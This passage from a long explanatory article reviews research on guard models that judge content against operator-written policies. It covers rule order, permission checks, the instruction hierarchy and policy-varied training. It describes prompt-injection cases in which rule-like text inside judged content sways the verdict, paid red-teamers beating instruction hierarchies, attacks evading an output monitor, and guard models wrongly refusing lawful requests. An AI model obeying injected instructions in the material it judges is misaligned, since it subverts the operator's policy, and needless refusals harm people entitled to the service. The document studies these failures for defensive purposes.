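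These scores are lower than the F1 of 82.9% that both safeguard models reached on OpenAI's 2022 moderation set, but the two measures are very different. If a test included five policies and a model judged each one correctly 86% of the time, independently, it would get all five right in 47% of cases. OpenAI does not say how many policies its test included, so the accuracy on each one is unknown. Safety training raised the larger model's score by 13.8 points, a much bigger gain than on the 2022 set.

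### Does the order of the rules matter?

When two rules contradict each other, there is no right answer under the policy, y\*(P, x), so researchers can't measure a model's accuracy. They can still check whether its verdicts are consistent, for example by changing the order of the rules. This should make no difference unless the policy gives earlier rules priority.

Li and colleagues tested policies whose rules were not meant to conflict. They compared each policy in its original order with rearranged versions, including one in reverse order.

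| Model | Accuracy, original order | Average accuracy, rearranged | Cases with a consistent verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 75.6% | 72.8% | 79.6% |
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning | 77.3% | 77.7% | 89.1% |
| GuardReasoner-3B | 60.7% | 67.1% | 65.7% |
| DynaGuard-8B | 81.7% | 74.2% | 86.7% |

DynaGuard-8B was the most accurate model with the original order but lost 7.4 points when the order changed, which put it behind the reasoning version of Qwen3-4B. GuardReasoner-3B's accuracy went up, but the model still changed its verdict for no good reason in about a third of cases. Some of the inconsistency may be ordinary variation between runs, but random variation alone probably would not lower accuracy as much as it fell for DynaGuard-8B.

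Training on varied policies may reduce the problem. Li and colleagues trained LPG-4B so that it would not see the same list of rules twice. Sadhu and colleagues found that the model identified the right rule about as reliably after they shuffled the list or added irrelevant rules.

The position of an exception can also matter. Weng and colleagues moved exceptions from within a policy's rules to a separate section at the front, and three people checked that the meaning had stayed the same. Not counting each model's normal variation between runs, the move still changed 9.1% of DeepSeek-V3.2's verdicts, 6.6% of Gemini-3-Flash's, 6.4% of Claude-Haiku-4.5's and 2.7% of GPT-5.4-mini's. The much larger GPT-5.6-sol showed no effect beyond normal variation. More capable models may be better at this, although one large model is not much evidence. All five are general-purpose models, and guard models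 may respond differently.

These results mean that an operator who adds or moves a rule could change verdicts on unrelated posts. The effect may well be larger when rules contradict each other, since their order might be the only clue to which one should apply. This is a guess, because none of these tests used contradictory rules.

### Do guard models honour a grant of permission?

Many exceptions depend on someone having permission. For instance, an employee may issue refunds while a manager's authorisation is active, but not after the manager withdraws it. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether guard models can tell these situations apart when reviewing the actions of AI agents.

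The researchers wrote 50 scenarios with AI assistance. Each scenario has a fixed policy, a fixed action, such as a $75 refund, and four versions of the evidence about whether the action is permitted. The policy allows the action in two versions and forbids it in the other two, so a model that always approves or always refuses gets exactly half of them right. Three annotators with security experience labelled the 200 cases independently and all agreed on 186. If a model approved an action, software carried it out in a test environment and checked the result.

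The main test used 40 of the scenarios, with 80 lawful and 80 forbidden cases.

| Model or guardrail | Forbidden actions carried out | Lawful actions carried out | Cases with no usable answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 0 | 80 | 0 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, reasoning | 0 | 80 | 0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 6 | 65 | 0 |
| NeMo self-check | 14 | 72 | 0 |
| Granite Guardian | 17 | 69 | 0 |
| PolicyGuard | 47 | 46 | 67 |
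| Nemotron | 58 | 76 | 12 |
| Qwen3Guard | 72 | 80 | 0 |

Qwen3Guard approved almost everything, which is unsurprising because it looks for harmful content and a refund is not harmful in itself. gpt-oss-safeguard-20b got a perfect score here, compared with 2.3% on SafePyramid's dependent rules, but the tasks were very different. Here it had to give one yes-or-no answer about one action, whereas SafePyramid required a complete list of broken rules. gpt-oss-safeguard-20b also got all 16 cases involving conditional exceptions right, while Granite Guardian got 75% and Nemotron 56%.

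A harder test used 1,215 requests from public examples for OpenFGA and Cedar, two systems that decide who can access what. Their policies are written in a formal language, and the systems' own decisions served as the correct answers. gpt-oss-safeguard-20b was correct 84.2% of the time. It wrongly approved 12 of 448 forbidden requests and wrongly refused 174 of 767 permitted ones. Qwen3.5-27B wrongly approved one request and wrongly refused ten.

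In one of the wrong refusals, a user named Diana asks to view an expense claim she submitted. The policy lets anyone who submits a claim edit it, and anyone who can edit a claim view it. Diana has permission only through the two rules combined, and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b refused her request. GPT-5.5's errors on SafePyramid were often the opposite kind, where it accepted an exception that did not apply. An operator therefore cannot assume that a model will be too strict when it misjudges an exception.

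A refusal may not reflect a judgment about whether the action is permitted. Jing and colleagues asked Qwen3.5-9B to write out the policy's requirements and its evidence along with its decision. In one run, it allowed none of the 80 forbidden actions but only 10 of the 80 lawful ones. This was because the software could not read the format of 125 of its 160 answers and blocked the action each time. The model itself had correctly refused only 22 of the forbidden actions. When the researchers forced the output into a valid format, the model still allowed no forbidden actions and approved 71 lawful ones.

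Adding a second reviewer can also block lawful requests. Jing and colleagues calculated the effect of requiring both Qwen3.5-27B and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b to approve the OpenFGA and Cedar requests. The second model would have stopped Qwen3.5-27B's one wrong approval, but it would also have blocked 171 lawful requests that Qwen3.5-27B had allowed.

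## Can the content being judged pass itself off as policy?

A post can contain sentences that read like rules. Someone on the children's site might complain about a school's policy and quote a line that allows penknives on camping trips. The classifier should treat that line as part of the post and apply the site's own ban on blades. If it gives the line any authority, the verdict no longer depends only on the operator's policy. Rule-like text in a post can normally change only the verdict on that post, whereas tampering with the stored policy can change every later verdict. But anyone who can post can write such text, without access to the operator's systems.

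### One sequence of tokens

A language model reads its input as a single sequence of tokens. In the harmony format, according to OpenAI's guide, special tokens mark where each message begins and ends, and a label gives the message's role, such as system, developer or user. These markers show where each piece of text came from, but they do not force the model to obey one piece and only examine another. The model has to learn that in training.

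Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?*, tested this with harmless requests. In one example, a model had to label the sentiment of a text that described a disappointing product launch and also contained a request for the word for a group of crows. GPT-4 correctly labeled the text negative but then added that a group of crows is called a murder, carrying out an instruction that it should only have classified.

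Their separation score is

separation = (requests obeyed as instructions but not as data) / (requests obeyed as instructions).

A model scores 100% on the test if it never obeys text it should only process. GPT-4 scored 20.8% with a plain prompt and 95.3% with one that explained which part to obey, although it had also helped to generate the test. Fine-tuning raised the average for seven smaller models from 37.5% to 95.5%, but it also made them less useful. They carried out 50.0% of the requests they should have, down from 67.8%. These models are now old, but *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) still reports the common diagnosis that models lack a mechanism for telling instructions from data.

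Guard models vary in how clearly they separate the policy from the content being judged. Llama Guard and ShieldGemma each combine the two in one prompt. The guard model described in *AprielGuard* (2025) also puts the instruction and the tagged content together, under the user role. gpt-oss-safeguard has separate messages for the policy and the content, but one template in OpenAI's user guide ends the policy prompt with a line for the content. An operator who filled in that line would put untrusted text in the same message as the policy, giving it the same rank.

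A guard model can also reply to the text it is supposed to classify instead of giving a verdict. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) found that 13.6% of Nemotron-Safety-8B's responses and 11.1% of Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B's were substantive replies of this kind. The operator's software may then block the content or let it through, depending on how it handles output it cannot parse.

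### The instruction hierarchy

OpenAI's main response to this problem is the instruction hierarchy, an order of priority among messages that models are trained to follow. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) proposed that models rank system messages above user messages, and user messages above text from tools such as web search. OpenAI later added developer messages, which rank between system and user messages.

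A model should follow a lower-ranking instruction when it is compatible with the higher-ranking ones. If a developer sets up a car-sales chatbot and a customer asks for answers in Spanish, the chatbot should comply, but it should ignore or refuse a request to sell a car for $1. To teach the model to follow compatible instructions, Wallace and colleagues split ordinary requests into parts, placed the parts in messages of different rank and trained the model to follow them all. When a lower-ranking instruction conflicted with a higher-ranking one, they trained the model to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranking instruction.

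Wallace and colleagues applied this training to GPT-3.5 Turbo. Robustness rose by up to 63% on the main tests and by up to 34% on kinds of attack left out of the training data. The model also refused some harmless requests that looked like attacks. Wallace and colleagues expected powerful attacks to keep working.

Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, express the hierarchy as a rule for narrowing down the acceptable responses. Let B₀ be all possible responses and Cᵢ the responses allowed by the message at rank i, counting down from the highest. Then

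Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if the two sets have any response in common, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ otherwise.

If the children's site's policy requires the answer 1 for a post about sharpening a knife, an instruction in the post to answer 0 has no effect. But if the policy never defines "blade", it might allow either 0 or 1 for a post about a potato peeler. The rule would then let an instruction in that post to answer 0 decide the verdict.

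Classification therefore needs a stricter rule than the general hierarchy. Wallace and colleagues argue that in what they call closed-domain tasks, such as summarising or translating a text, the model should follow no instruction in the input, even a compatible one. Judging a post against a policy is the same sort of task.

### How gpt-oss-safeguard ranks messages

OpenAI trained gpt-oss-safeguard to rank system messages above developer messages, and developer messages above user messages, using examples of messages that conflicted. The user guide puts the policy in the system message, but that term has two meanings. In the harmony format, the system message mainly contains settings such as the reasoning effort, and the developer message contains what other formats call the system prompt. Software that converts an ordinary chat request into harmony may therefore move the policy to the developer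 message. Zhang and colleagues put it there when they tested the model on SafePyramid.

OpenAI's October 2025 technical report compares the safeguard models with their gpt-oss base models. Each score is the share of cases in which the model followed the higher-ranking message, so higher is better.

| Test | Messages in conflict | gpt-oss-120b | safeguard-120b | gpt-oss-20b | safeguard-20b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
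| Keeping the system prompt secret | System and user | 0.832 | 0.993 | 0.881 | 0.867 |
| Resisting hijacking | System and user | 0.780 | 0.728 | 0.639 | 0.512 |
| Not saying a banned phrase | System and user | 0.912 | 0.807 | 0.793 | 0.642 |
| Not revealing a password | System and user | 0.965 | 1.000 | 0.947 | 0.930 |
| Not saying a banned phrase | Developer and user | 0.909 | 0.789 | 0.661 | 0.439 |
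| Not revealing a password | Developer and user | 1.000 | 0.991 | 0.946 | 0.921 |

In the hijacking test, the user's message is meant to make the model say something that the system message allows only under a secret condition. The last four rows come from a separate table in the report, whose final column repeats the heading "gpt-oss-safeguard-120b". The column order in the report's other tables indicates that this column contains the 20b model's scores.

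The safeguard models did worse than their base models in ten of the twelve comparisons. Both exceptions involve the larger model, which was much better at keeping the system prompt secret and slightly better at protecting a password in the system message. OpenAI gives no sample sizes, so the smallest differences may be noise. The drop in phrase protection is less likely to be. When the developer message banned a phrase, the larger safeguard model failed 21.1% of the time, compared with 9.1% for its base model, and the smaller one failed 56.1% of the time, compared with 33.9%.

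OpenAI says that more research is needed to explain the decline. Training for classification may have eroded some of what the base models had learned about handling conflicting messages in conversation, but no published experiment has tested this. The result does show that a model trained on examples of conflicting messages may still fail to rank them reliably.

The policy's placement may matter too. The smaller safeguard model protected a phrase 64.2% of the time when the ban was in the system message and 43.9% when it was in the developer message. For the larger model, the gap was under two percentage points.

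### Do chat results carry over to classification?

OpenAI ran these tests in chat settings and didn't ask the models to classify anything under a policy, so the scores don't measure how often a post can change a verdict. A model given a policy and asked for a label might treat the user message as material to examine, which would make it more resistant than it was in the chat tests. The technical report includes no test of message priority during classification.

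The hijacking and phrase tests, where both safeguard models declined, are more relevant to a classifier than the tests about secrets. A classifier usually has no password to protect, but its verdict is a short piece of text that an outsider may want to control.

Research on general-purpose models is a reason to be cautious about relying on chat results. *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tested 32 model configurations on two kinds of conflict between instructions. On average, the models followed the higher-ranking instruction in 84.6% of cases when a user contradicted the system message, but in only 69.6% when the conflicting instruction was in text returned by a tool. Grok 4.20 scored 92.7% on the first kind and 61.2% on the second. A post under review sits in the user message, but like tool output, it is there for the model to process.

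One group of their tests is fairly similar to content causing a classifier to give a false verdict. Text returned by a tool contained an instruction to misreport the information in that text, and the models resisted in 45.4% of cases on average. Claude Opus 4.6, however, resisted every conflicting instruction in the tool tests.

Role labels do not help every model either. Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Choose Sides*, gave eight models pairs of incompatible instructions, such as answering in JSON (a structured data format) or in plain prose. They compared two arrangements:

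system authority = (rate of following the system message when the user message contradicts it) − (rate of following the first instruction when both are in the user message).

A positive number means the system label adds authority. The figure was +0.20 for gpt-oss-20b, the base of the smaller safeguard model, and −0.29 for Llama-3.1-8B, which followed the system message in only 10% of conflicts. Gemma-3-27B scored +0.02, probably because its chat template has no system role and adds the system text to the user's turn. These tests used conflicts over format and style, so the results might differ for safety rules.

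### Is internal use a sufficient answer?

OpenAI says the instruction hierarchy matters less for gpt-oss-safeguard because it does not recommend the models as the main thing end users interact with. Its report describes the recommended uses as "internal only".

This is a good reason to worry less about secrets, because a person whose post goes through the classifier normally sees none of its output and cannot read the policy from it. It is a much weaker reason to discount the hijacking and phrase results, because the user guide recommends the model for labelling posts and messages, which outsiders write. Wallace and colleagues describe the same situation with an email assistant. A stranger never talks to the assistant, but it reads the stranger's email and may act on instructions in it.

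An outsider is still at a disadvantage compared with a chat user, because they cannot see the policy or the model's reasoning. On many services, though, they can see whether a post stays up and try again if it does not. Repeated attempts seem to matter in tests by Guo and colleagues, who paid 127 people to try to make models break higher-ranking instructions. Against GPT-5-Mini, only 1.5% of attempts succeeded, but people averaged about 33 attempts per task and eventually succeeded in 36.2% of tasks. The participants were chatting with the model and had a financial incentive, so these figures are not estimates for a moderation service.

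### Results from newer training

OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) presents Guo and colleagues' work as a way to make models rank messages more reliably. During training, an attacking model repeatedly wrote low-ranking messages designed to make GPT-5-Mini break a higher-ranking instruction, and simple programs checked the responses. Guo and colleagues avoided using model-based judges to assign rewards, partly because the text being judged can mislead such judges.

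The training raised GPT-5-Mini's score from 0.76 to 0.91 on one public test of conflicts between developer and user messages. In the tests with paid participants, the share of tasks in which a participant succeeded fell from 36.2% to 11.7%. The trained model did slightly worse on general chat quality. Guo and colleagues did not retrain gpt-oss-safeguard, but their results suggest that its low scores do not reflect an unavoidable limit of language models.

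In another test, a second copy of the trained model served as an output monitor. It received the hierarchy's rules and the whole conversation, including the attacker's text, and judged whether the first model had followed the rules. This is much the same job as a policy-conditioned classifier does. Participants succeeded in 19 of 268 tasks with the monitor, compared with 31 of 265 without it. Chance could account for the difference, and in each of those 19 tasks an attack got past both the model and its monitor.

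## How does training decide whether a model follows new policy text?

A model that receives the same policy in every training example has no need to read it. Suppose a developer trains a classifier on thousands of posts from the children's site and puts the same two rules in every prompt. The classifier could learn to apply the rules, or it could simply learn that posts about knives are violations. Both approaches give the right label every time. If P₀ is the policy used throughout training, there is a function g of the content alone for which

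g(x) = f(P₀, x)

on every post. Training rewards g and f equally, and a test that uses P₀ cannot tell them apart. The difference appears only when the cookery site installs its own rules and the classifier still flags the question about sharpening a chef's knife. *SingGuard* describes this as a shortcut from surface patterns in the content to fixed safety labels. Meta varied Llama Guard's category list during training to discourage it.

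### Do existing guard models take the shortcut?

*Domain Generalizable AI Guardrails with Augmented Policy Training* (Liu, Baldini and colleagues, 2026) compared five guard models with the general-purpose models they were built from, on two tests. The first used general hazard categories from MLCommons, which are similar to those the guards had learned. The second had 2,333 cases about risks in financial services, such as misconduct and the disclosure of confidential information. Every prompt included the relevant policy. The table gives F1 scores on a scale from 0 to 1.

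| Guard model | General hazards: guard | General hazards: base model | Financial risks: guard | Financial risks: base model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Granite Guardian 8B | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.86 |

All five guards scored lower on the financial policy, and four fell below their own base models. The exception was Llama Guard 3 1B, whose weak base model flagged nearly everything (recall 0.98, precision 0.38).

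Llama Guard 3 8B had almost the same precision on financial risks as its base model, but it missed more violations, with a recall of 0.55 against 0.83. Memorised categories may not fully explain this, because the guard's recall was also lower on general hazards (0.66 against 0.90). Safety training seems to have made it less likely to flag content of any kind.

Errors on individual rules support the shortcut explanation more directly. Seven models, including four of these guards, missed an average of 57% of violations of a rule on impartiality in financial services. They missed only 17% of violations involving personal information, a category that overlaps with the MLCommons list.

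### Changing the policy during training

Augmented Policy Training, a method from Liu and colleagues, makes two kinds of change to the policy in some training examples so that a model cannot rely on a fixed list.

- **Category deletion** removes between one and five categories at random and renumbers the rest. If the content violates any categories, at least one of those stays in the policy, so the content is still a violation.
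- **Guideline editing** starts with content that the policy allows. Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrites the category most likely to cover it, or adds a new category, and the label changes to "violation". If the content is plainly harmless, the policy and the label stay as they are.

On the children's site, for example, an editor might extend the definition of a blade to include vegetable peelers. An unchanged post about peeling carrots would then become a violation.

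Liu and colleagues trained two small models on general hazards, once normally and once with the altered policies. The last column of the table shows whether the model named the right financial category, which is harder than recognising that some rule was broken.

| Model and training | General hazards, F1 | Financial risks, F1 | Naming the financial category, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, no guard training | 0.72 | 0.54 | 0.19 |
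| Llama 3.2 1B, ordinary training | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.02 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, altered policies | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.39 |
| Gemma 2 2B, no guard training | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.19 |
| Gemma 2 2B, ordinary training | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.01 |
| Gemma 2 2B, altered policies | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.34 |

This is better evidence than the comparison of finished guards, because the starting model and the source data stay the same. After ordinary training, both models lost almost all their ability to name a financial category, though they named general hazards well, with an F1 of 0.80. They had apparently learned which code went with which kind of content and could not use a new list.

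Training with altered policies raised the 1-billion-parameter Llama model's score on financial risks from 0.71 to 0.83, level with the much larger Granite Guardian 8B. Gemma benefited less. It regained most of the performance it had lost in ordinary training, but was no better at detecting financial violations than before any guard training.

The extra examples alone do not explain the improvement. When Liu and colleagues duplicated the original data to match the size of the larger training set, the Llama model's F1 fell to 0.67, while category deletion alone raised it to 0.77.

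Guideline editing alone made the model flag everything, probably because every edited policy in training came with the label "violation". The model could therefore learn a second shortcut, which was to flag content whenever the policy looked unfamiliar. Category deletion also produces unfamiliar policies, but some of them come with the label "safe", which may be why the two changes worked well only together.

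### Which way does the label change?

Augmented Policy Training changes policies in two ways, and neither turns a violation into allowed content. Guideline editing only makes policies stricter, and category deletion always keeps a reason to flag harmful content. A model trained this way learns to enforce new prohibitions but is not trained to accept looser definitions. Its score of 0.83 is weak evidence of how it would respond if someone narrowed "blade" to mean only swords and daggers.

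Liu and colleagues chose this approach because adding a prohibition is enough to make allowed content a violation, while making harmful content safe is harder. Harmful content may break several rules at once, and an automatic editor would have to loosen all of them correctly. If the editor missed one, the training example would have the wrong label.

Other methods differ in what they change and which labels can change as a result.

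| Training method | What changes while the content stays the same | Effect on the label |
|---|---|---|
| Augmented Policy Training | Categories removed, definitions widened or added | Allowed to violation only |
| Llama Guard | Categories removed | Violation to allowed only |
| PolicyShiftGuard | One policy that blocks an image, one that permits it | Both verdicts, as a pair |
| SingGuard | Rules widened, narrowed, added or given exemptions | Both directions |
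| AdaGuard | Permissions, conditions, thresholds and exceptions | Compliance changes, with no breakdown by direction |
| LPG | The other rules in the list, and their order | None |

Augmented Policy Training and Llama Guard's training each change labels in only one direction, so they may give models opposite habits.

### Learning from pairs of verdicts

Song and colleagues trained PolicyShiftGuard to judge the same image differently under different policies. They started from Qwen2.5-VL and trained it in two stages. The first stage used 3,000 examples and shuffled the policies' order and labels so that the model could not memorise their positions. The second used 1,908 matched pairs with the same image and risk category, where one policy blocked the image and the other permitted it.

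Ordinary training treats the two halves of a pair as separate examples. PolicyShiftGuard's second stage also compares them directly, using the loss

L = max(0, m − [s(q⁺) − s(q⁻)]).

Here, s is the model's score for "unsafe", q⁺ is the prompt with the blocking policy, q⁻ is the prompt with the permitting policy, and m is the required gap between the two scores. Training reduces L toward zero.

Take the image of someone brandishing a kitchen knife, which the schools policy blocks and the general social-media policy permits. Suppose that m is 1 and that the model flags any image scoring above 0. (These numbers are only for illustration.) If the image scores 2.0 under the schools policy and 1.6 under the social-media policy, the model flags it both times. The gap is 0.4, so

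L = max(0, 1 − 0.4) = 0.6.

If the model ignored the policy, both scores would be identical and the loss would be 1. If training moved the scores to 1.2 and −0.3, the gap would be 1.5, the loss would be zero and both verdicts would be correct. A large enough gap does not guarantee correct verdicts. Scores of 3.0 and 1.5 would also give a loss of zero, but the model would flag both prompts. Other terms in the training objective therefore push each prompt's score towards its correct label.

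The next table shows the effect of each training stage. "Familiar" policies appeared in the first stage, and "new" policies appeared in neither. PSS is the policy shift score.

| Model | Familiar policies, F1 | Familiar policies, PSS | New policies, F1 | New policies, PSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, before training | 29.0 | 9.5 | 12.1 | 0.0 |
| 7B after the first stage | 87.8 | 83.1 | 57.9 | 57.5 |
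| PolicyShiftGuard-7B | 86.8 | 73.8 | 67.0 | 70.4 |
| PolicyShiftGuard-3B | 85.6 | 79.0 | 47.8 | 50.5 |

The final 7B model's F1 averaged 76.9 across familiar and new policies. Training on pairs raised its policy shift score on new policies by 12.9 points but lowered the score on familiar ones by 9.3. The 3B model did well on familiar policies and much worse on new ones, so it seems to have relied more on the particular rules it was trained on.

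The second stage of training depended on the loss that compares the two halves of a pair. When Song and colleagues removed that loss but kept the second-stage examples, the 7B model's average F1 fell to 59.2, from 72.9 after the first stage. Training the model to reason before answering did not help either, and that version averaged 64.6. But reasoning had made the general-purpose model Qwen3-4B more responsive to deleted rules, so the value of reasoning may depend on the model and the task.

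### Changing rules in text and agent records

SingGuard's training data includes all four possible outcomes of a policy change: unsafe content stays unsafe or becomes safe, and safe content stays safe or becomes unsafe. The cases where the label stays the same prevent the second shortcut, in which the model changes its verdict whenever it sees an unfamiliar rule. Ant Group also showed the model full policies, partial policies, single rules and reworded summaries. A language model proposed new rules, and other models checked that these rules applied to the content and were general enough to use as policy.

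SingGuard can give a quick verdict, reason about the rules and then give a final answer. According to *SingGuard*, ordinary training can make the quick verdict "sticky", so that the reasoning merely justifies it. This is a particular problem when the policy has changed, because the quick verdict may reflect the old categories. Ant Group therefore added a reinforcement learning stage that rewards the final answer, with 0.8 for the right safe-or-unsafe label and 0.2 for the right rule, and leaves the first word, which is the quick verdict, out of the update. The model can then earn the full reward by correcting a wrong quick verdict. SingGuard was more accurate on changed rules than a different model, but that comparison does not show how much the changed labels contributed.

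When Feng and colleagues trained AdaGuard, they changed the evidence as well as the policy. In some examples the policy stayed the same, but the record showed that an agent had refused an action instead of carrying it out, or that it had authorisation. The model therefore had to connect the rule to what happened. It also had to list every broken rule. If a case broke two rules and the model named only one, the reward was about 0.33, compared with 1 for a complete answer.

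Training can greatly change how a model responds to policy text, as it did with AdaGuard. Feng and colleagues built the 8-billion-parameter version from Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B, the fixed-taxonomy model that caught only 6 of DynaBench's 267 violations. After training on 10,939 examples, AdaGuard-8B caught 200. It also raised more false alarms, with a precision of 77.2%, but its F1 rose to 76.1%.

Feng and colleagues did not test the parts of their method separately, so their results don't show whether the changed policies alone caused this improvement. AdaGuard's advantage also depends on the test. On Feng and colleagues' test set, AdaGuard-8B was 89.5% accurate and DynaGuard-8B 64.1%. On DynaBench, which Hoover and colleagues built along with DynaGuard's training data, DynaGuard-8B scored 80.1% and AdaGuard-8B 76.8%. Each model outperformed the other on the test that resembled its own training,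 so even training on varied policies does not seem to make a model equally good with every kind of rule.

### Varying the list without changing the answer

Li and colleagues trained LPG-4B on about 40,000 examples, each with a new list of four to ten rules. They drew the rules from a larger collection, shuffled them and sometimes mixed in rules from other sources, which discourages the model from memorising an order or a fixed list. But the list always included any rule the content broke, so this method never produces an example in which the same harmful content is labelled "safe" because its rule has been removed.

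LPG, short for Latent Policy Guardrail, also reasons in an unusual way. For each training example, a larger model, Qwen3-32B, first wrote an explanation of what the user wanted and which rules applied. LPG learned to replace this explanation with ten "latent tokens", internal states that the model feeds back into itself without turning them into words. It then gives a verdict and the number of any broken rule. During training, its internal state just before the verdict had to match that of a teacher model working from the written explanation. Without this requirement, accuracy fell by nearly 20 points. LPG took about 0.75 seconds per case on average, compared with 8.4 seconds for the version of Qwen3-4B that writes out its reasoning.

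On the modified DynaBench, which removes the violated rule from some cases, LPG-4B was 72.2% accurate and DynaGuard-8B 71.8%, so LPG's varied lists gave it almost no advantage. But LPG changed nearly half of its "unsafe" verdicts in Sadhu and colleagues' deletion test. A model can evidently learn to respond to some deletions without training on matched examples, perhaps because its base model already follows instructions.

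Li and colleagues argue that DynaGuard's specialised training weakened this ability, since DynaGuard-8B responded to deleted rules less often than Qwen3-4B. This is plausible and agrees with Liu and colleagues' results on financial risks. But DynaGuard-8B was trained from Qwen3-8B, so a fair test would compare those two models.

### Does learning to obey remove the trained prior?

A classifier trained to follow an intended loosening of its policy will also follow the same text when it is a mistake or an attack, because it cannot distinguish these cases. For example, PolicyShiftGuard's training lowers the "unsafe" score of an image of a knife whenever the policy permits the image.

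It is less certain how far this effect spreads. A model that has learned to permit swimwear and kitchen knives on some services might also permit serious threats if the policy allowed them, or it might keep its trained tendency to flag them. Results so far only indirectly support the inference that training a model to obey policies weakens its resistance to bad policies in general.

The closest evidence comes from Piao and colleagues, who trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on one policy at a time and tested it on all five policies in their benchmark, SafeEditBench. The table covers their strictest policy and their most permissive one, under which every image is safe. Scores are accuracy for the permissive policy and F1 for the others.

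| Training | Most permissive policy | Second policy | Third policy | Fourth policy | Strictest policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.5 | 20.6 | 37.4 | 70.9 | 70.3 |
| Supervised, most permissive policy | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reinforcement learning, most permissive policy | 50.0 | 20.6 | 35.0 | 71.0 | 65.7 |
| Supervised, strictest policy | 40.7 | 19.2 | 41.0 | 73.0 | 84.4 |
| Reinforcement learning, strictest policy | 42.4 | 18.4 | 37.8 | 71.6 | 72.9 |

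Supervised training on the permissive policy produced a model that called every image safe, whatever the policy said. This is an extreme case of the shortcut, because every training label was "safe" and the model could fit the labels without using the image or the policy. Reinforcement learning on the same policy kept most of the model's ability to find violations. But the resulting model had barely learned to follow the policy, since it still flagged half the images under a policy that allowed them all.

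In this experiment, only the model that had lost its resistance to harmful content accepted the permissive policy. That fits the suspected trade-off but does not establish it. Matched pairs are meant to teach a model to tell policies apart, which training on a single policy cannot do.

A model may also keep following a pattern that held across all its training policies, even when a new policy breaks it. All the privacy policies used to train PolicyShiftGuard banned particular things, such as identity cards. One of the new policies, for a bank's identity checks, did the opposite, blocking any image that did not show an identity document or bank card. PolicyShiftGuard-7B was right in only 15.3% of the privacy cases under that policy, compared with 92.0% for Gemini 3 Flash. A model that passed nearly everything scored 0%, so almost all of these cases seem to have required blocking. PolicyShiftGuard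 was apparently still passing ordinary photographs because they contained nothing its earlier policies had banned. Its base model did even worse, at 4.7%, so this tendency may have predated the training.

A model may also learn to enforce a prohibition whatever the policy says. Every nudity policy in PolicyShiftGuard's training blocks sexualised images of children, so no matched pair taught the model to allow them. It may have learned to follow the policy on swimwear but always block these images, though Song and colleagues report no test in which a policy omits the rule.

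To test the trade-off directly, researchers could train two copies of one model on the same content and the same number of examples. They would train the first copy only on policy changes that make the rules stricter, and the second on changes in both directions. They would then give both copies policies that permit serious harms that the policy changes in training didn't cover. If the second copy allowed much more of that content, training it to accept looser rules would have weakened its trained prior beyond the cases in its training.

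## Does any baseline judgment survive, and should one be built in?

Suppose a guard model receives a policy that allows all posts about knives, including threats, and still flags a post that threatens a neighbour. The flag is only weak evidence that the model has a minimum standard of its own, because a leftover habit from training would produce the same verdict and might disappear with a small change of wording.

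### A trained prior, a refusal and a baseline

A trained prior, the leaning a model picks up in training, survives a bad policy, but nobody chose which judgments should remain. Some flags persisted after Li and colleagues deleted a rule, probably because of priors like this, and how many persisted varied widely between models.

When a model refuses to classify a text, the operator gets no label, and the operator's software has to handle the refusal like any other answer it cannot parse. A model may refuse to classify a description of violence that breaks no rule, so a refusal that looks like caution can be a mistake.

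A baseline is a set of judgments that someone deliberately keeps in force whatever policy the operator supplies. To count as one, it should meet three conditions:

- **Specified.** Someone has written down what content it covers.
- **Stable.** The verdict on that content stays the same when the policy changes.
- **Measured.** Someone has tested it under bad policies as well as good ones, and reported how often it fails.

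Let B be the content that the baseline covers. A simple measure of stability is the lowest detection rate under any policy tested:

floor = minimum over P of Pr(f(P, x) = unsafe, given that x is in B).

Suppose B is credible threats, and a tester runs the same 100 threats under four policies. The classifier flags 95 under the intended policy, 93 under one with a narrowed definition, 70 under an empty policy and 40 under one that explicitly permits threats. The average is about 75%, but the floor, or lowest rate, is 40%, and an attacker who could edit the policy would choose the version that flags the fewest threats. The true minimum may be below 40%, since nobody can test every policy. The tester also needs to include harmless messages, because a classifier that flags everything would have a floor of 100%.

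The test results described earlier for Llama Guard, DynaGuard and gpt-oss-safeguard don't show a baseline judgment of this kind. Llama Guard's training works against one, because it rewards the answer "safe" when the relevant category is missing from the policy.

### What OpenAI's "baseline safety" scores measure

The "baseline safety scores" in OpenAI's technical report on gpt-oss-safeguard measure how safely the models reply in chat, not how they judge content as classifiers. OpenAI sent the models requests for disallowed content, such as hateful text or illicit advice, as a chat user would, and a second model graded each reply. The score is the share of replies that were not unsafe under OpenAI's own policies.

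Both safeguard models scored between 0.955 and 1.000 in every category on the older set of requests. OpenAI considers that set too easy to be informative and built a harder one from longer, less straightforward conversations. The table gives some results on the harder set.

| Category | gpt-oss-120b | safeguard-120b | gpt-oss-20b | safeguard-20b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content involving minors | 0.967 | 0.945 | 0.866 | 0.967 |
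| Threatening harassment | 0.832 | 0.767 | 0.819 | 0.778 |
| Violent illicit advice | 0.817 | 0.792 | 0.744 | 0.657 |
| Suicidal or self-harm intent | 0.950 | 0.864 | 0.893 | 0.835 |

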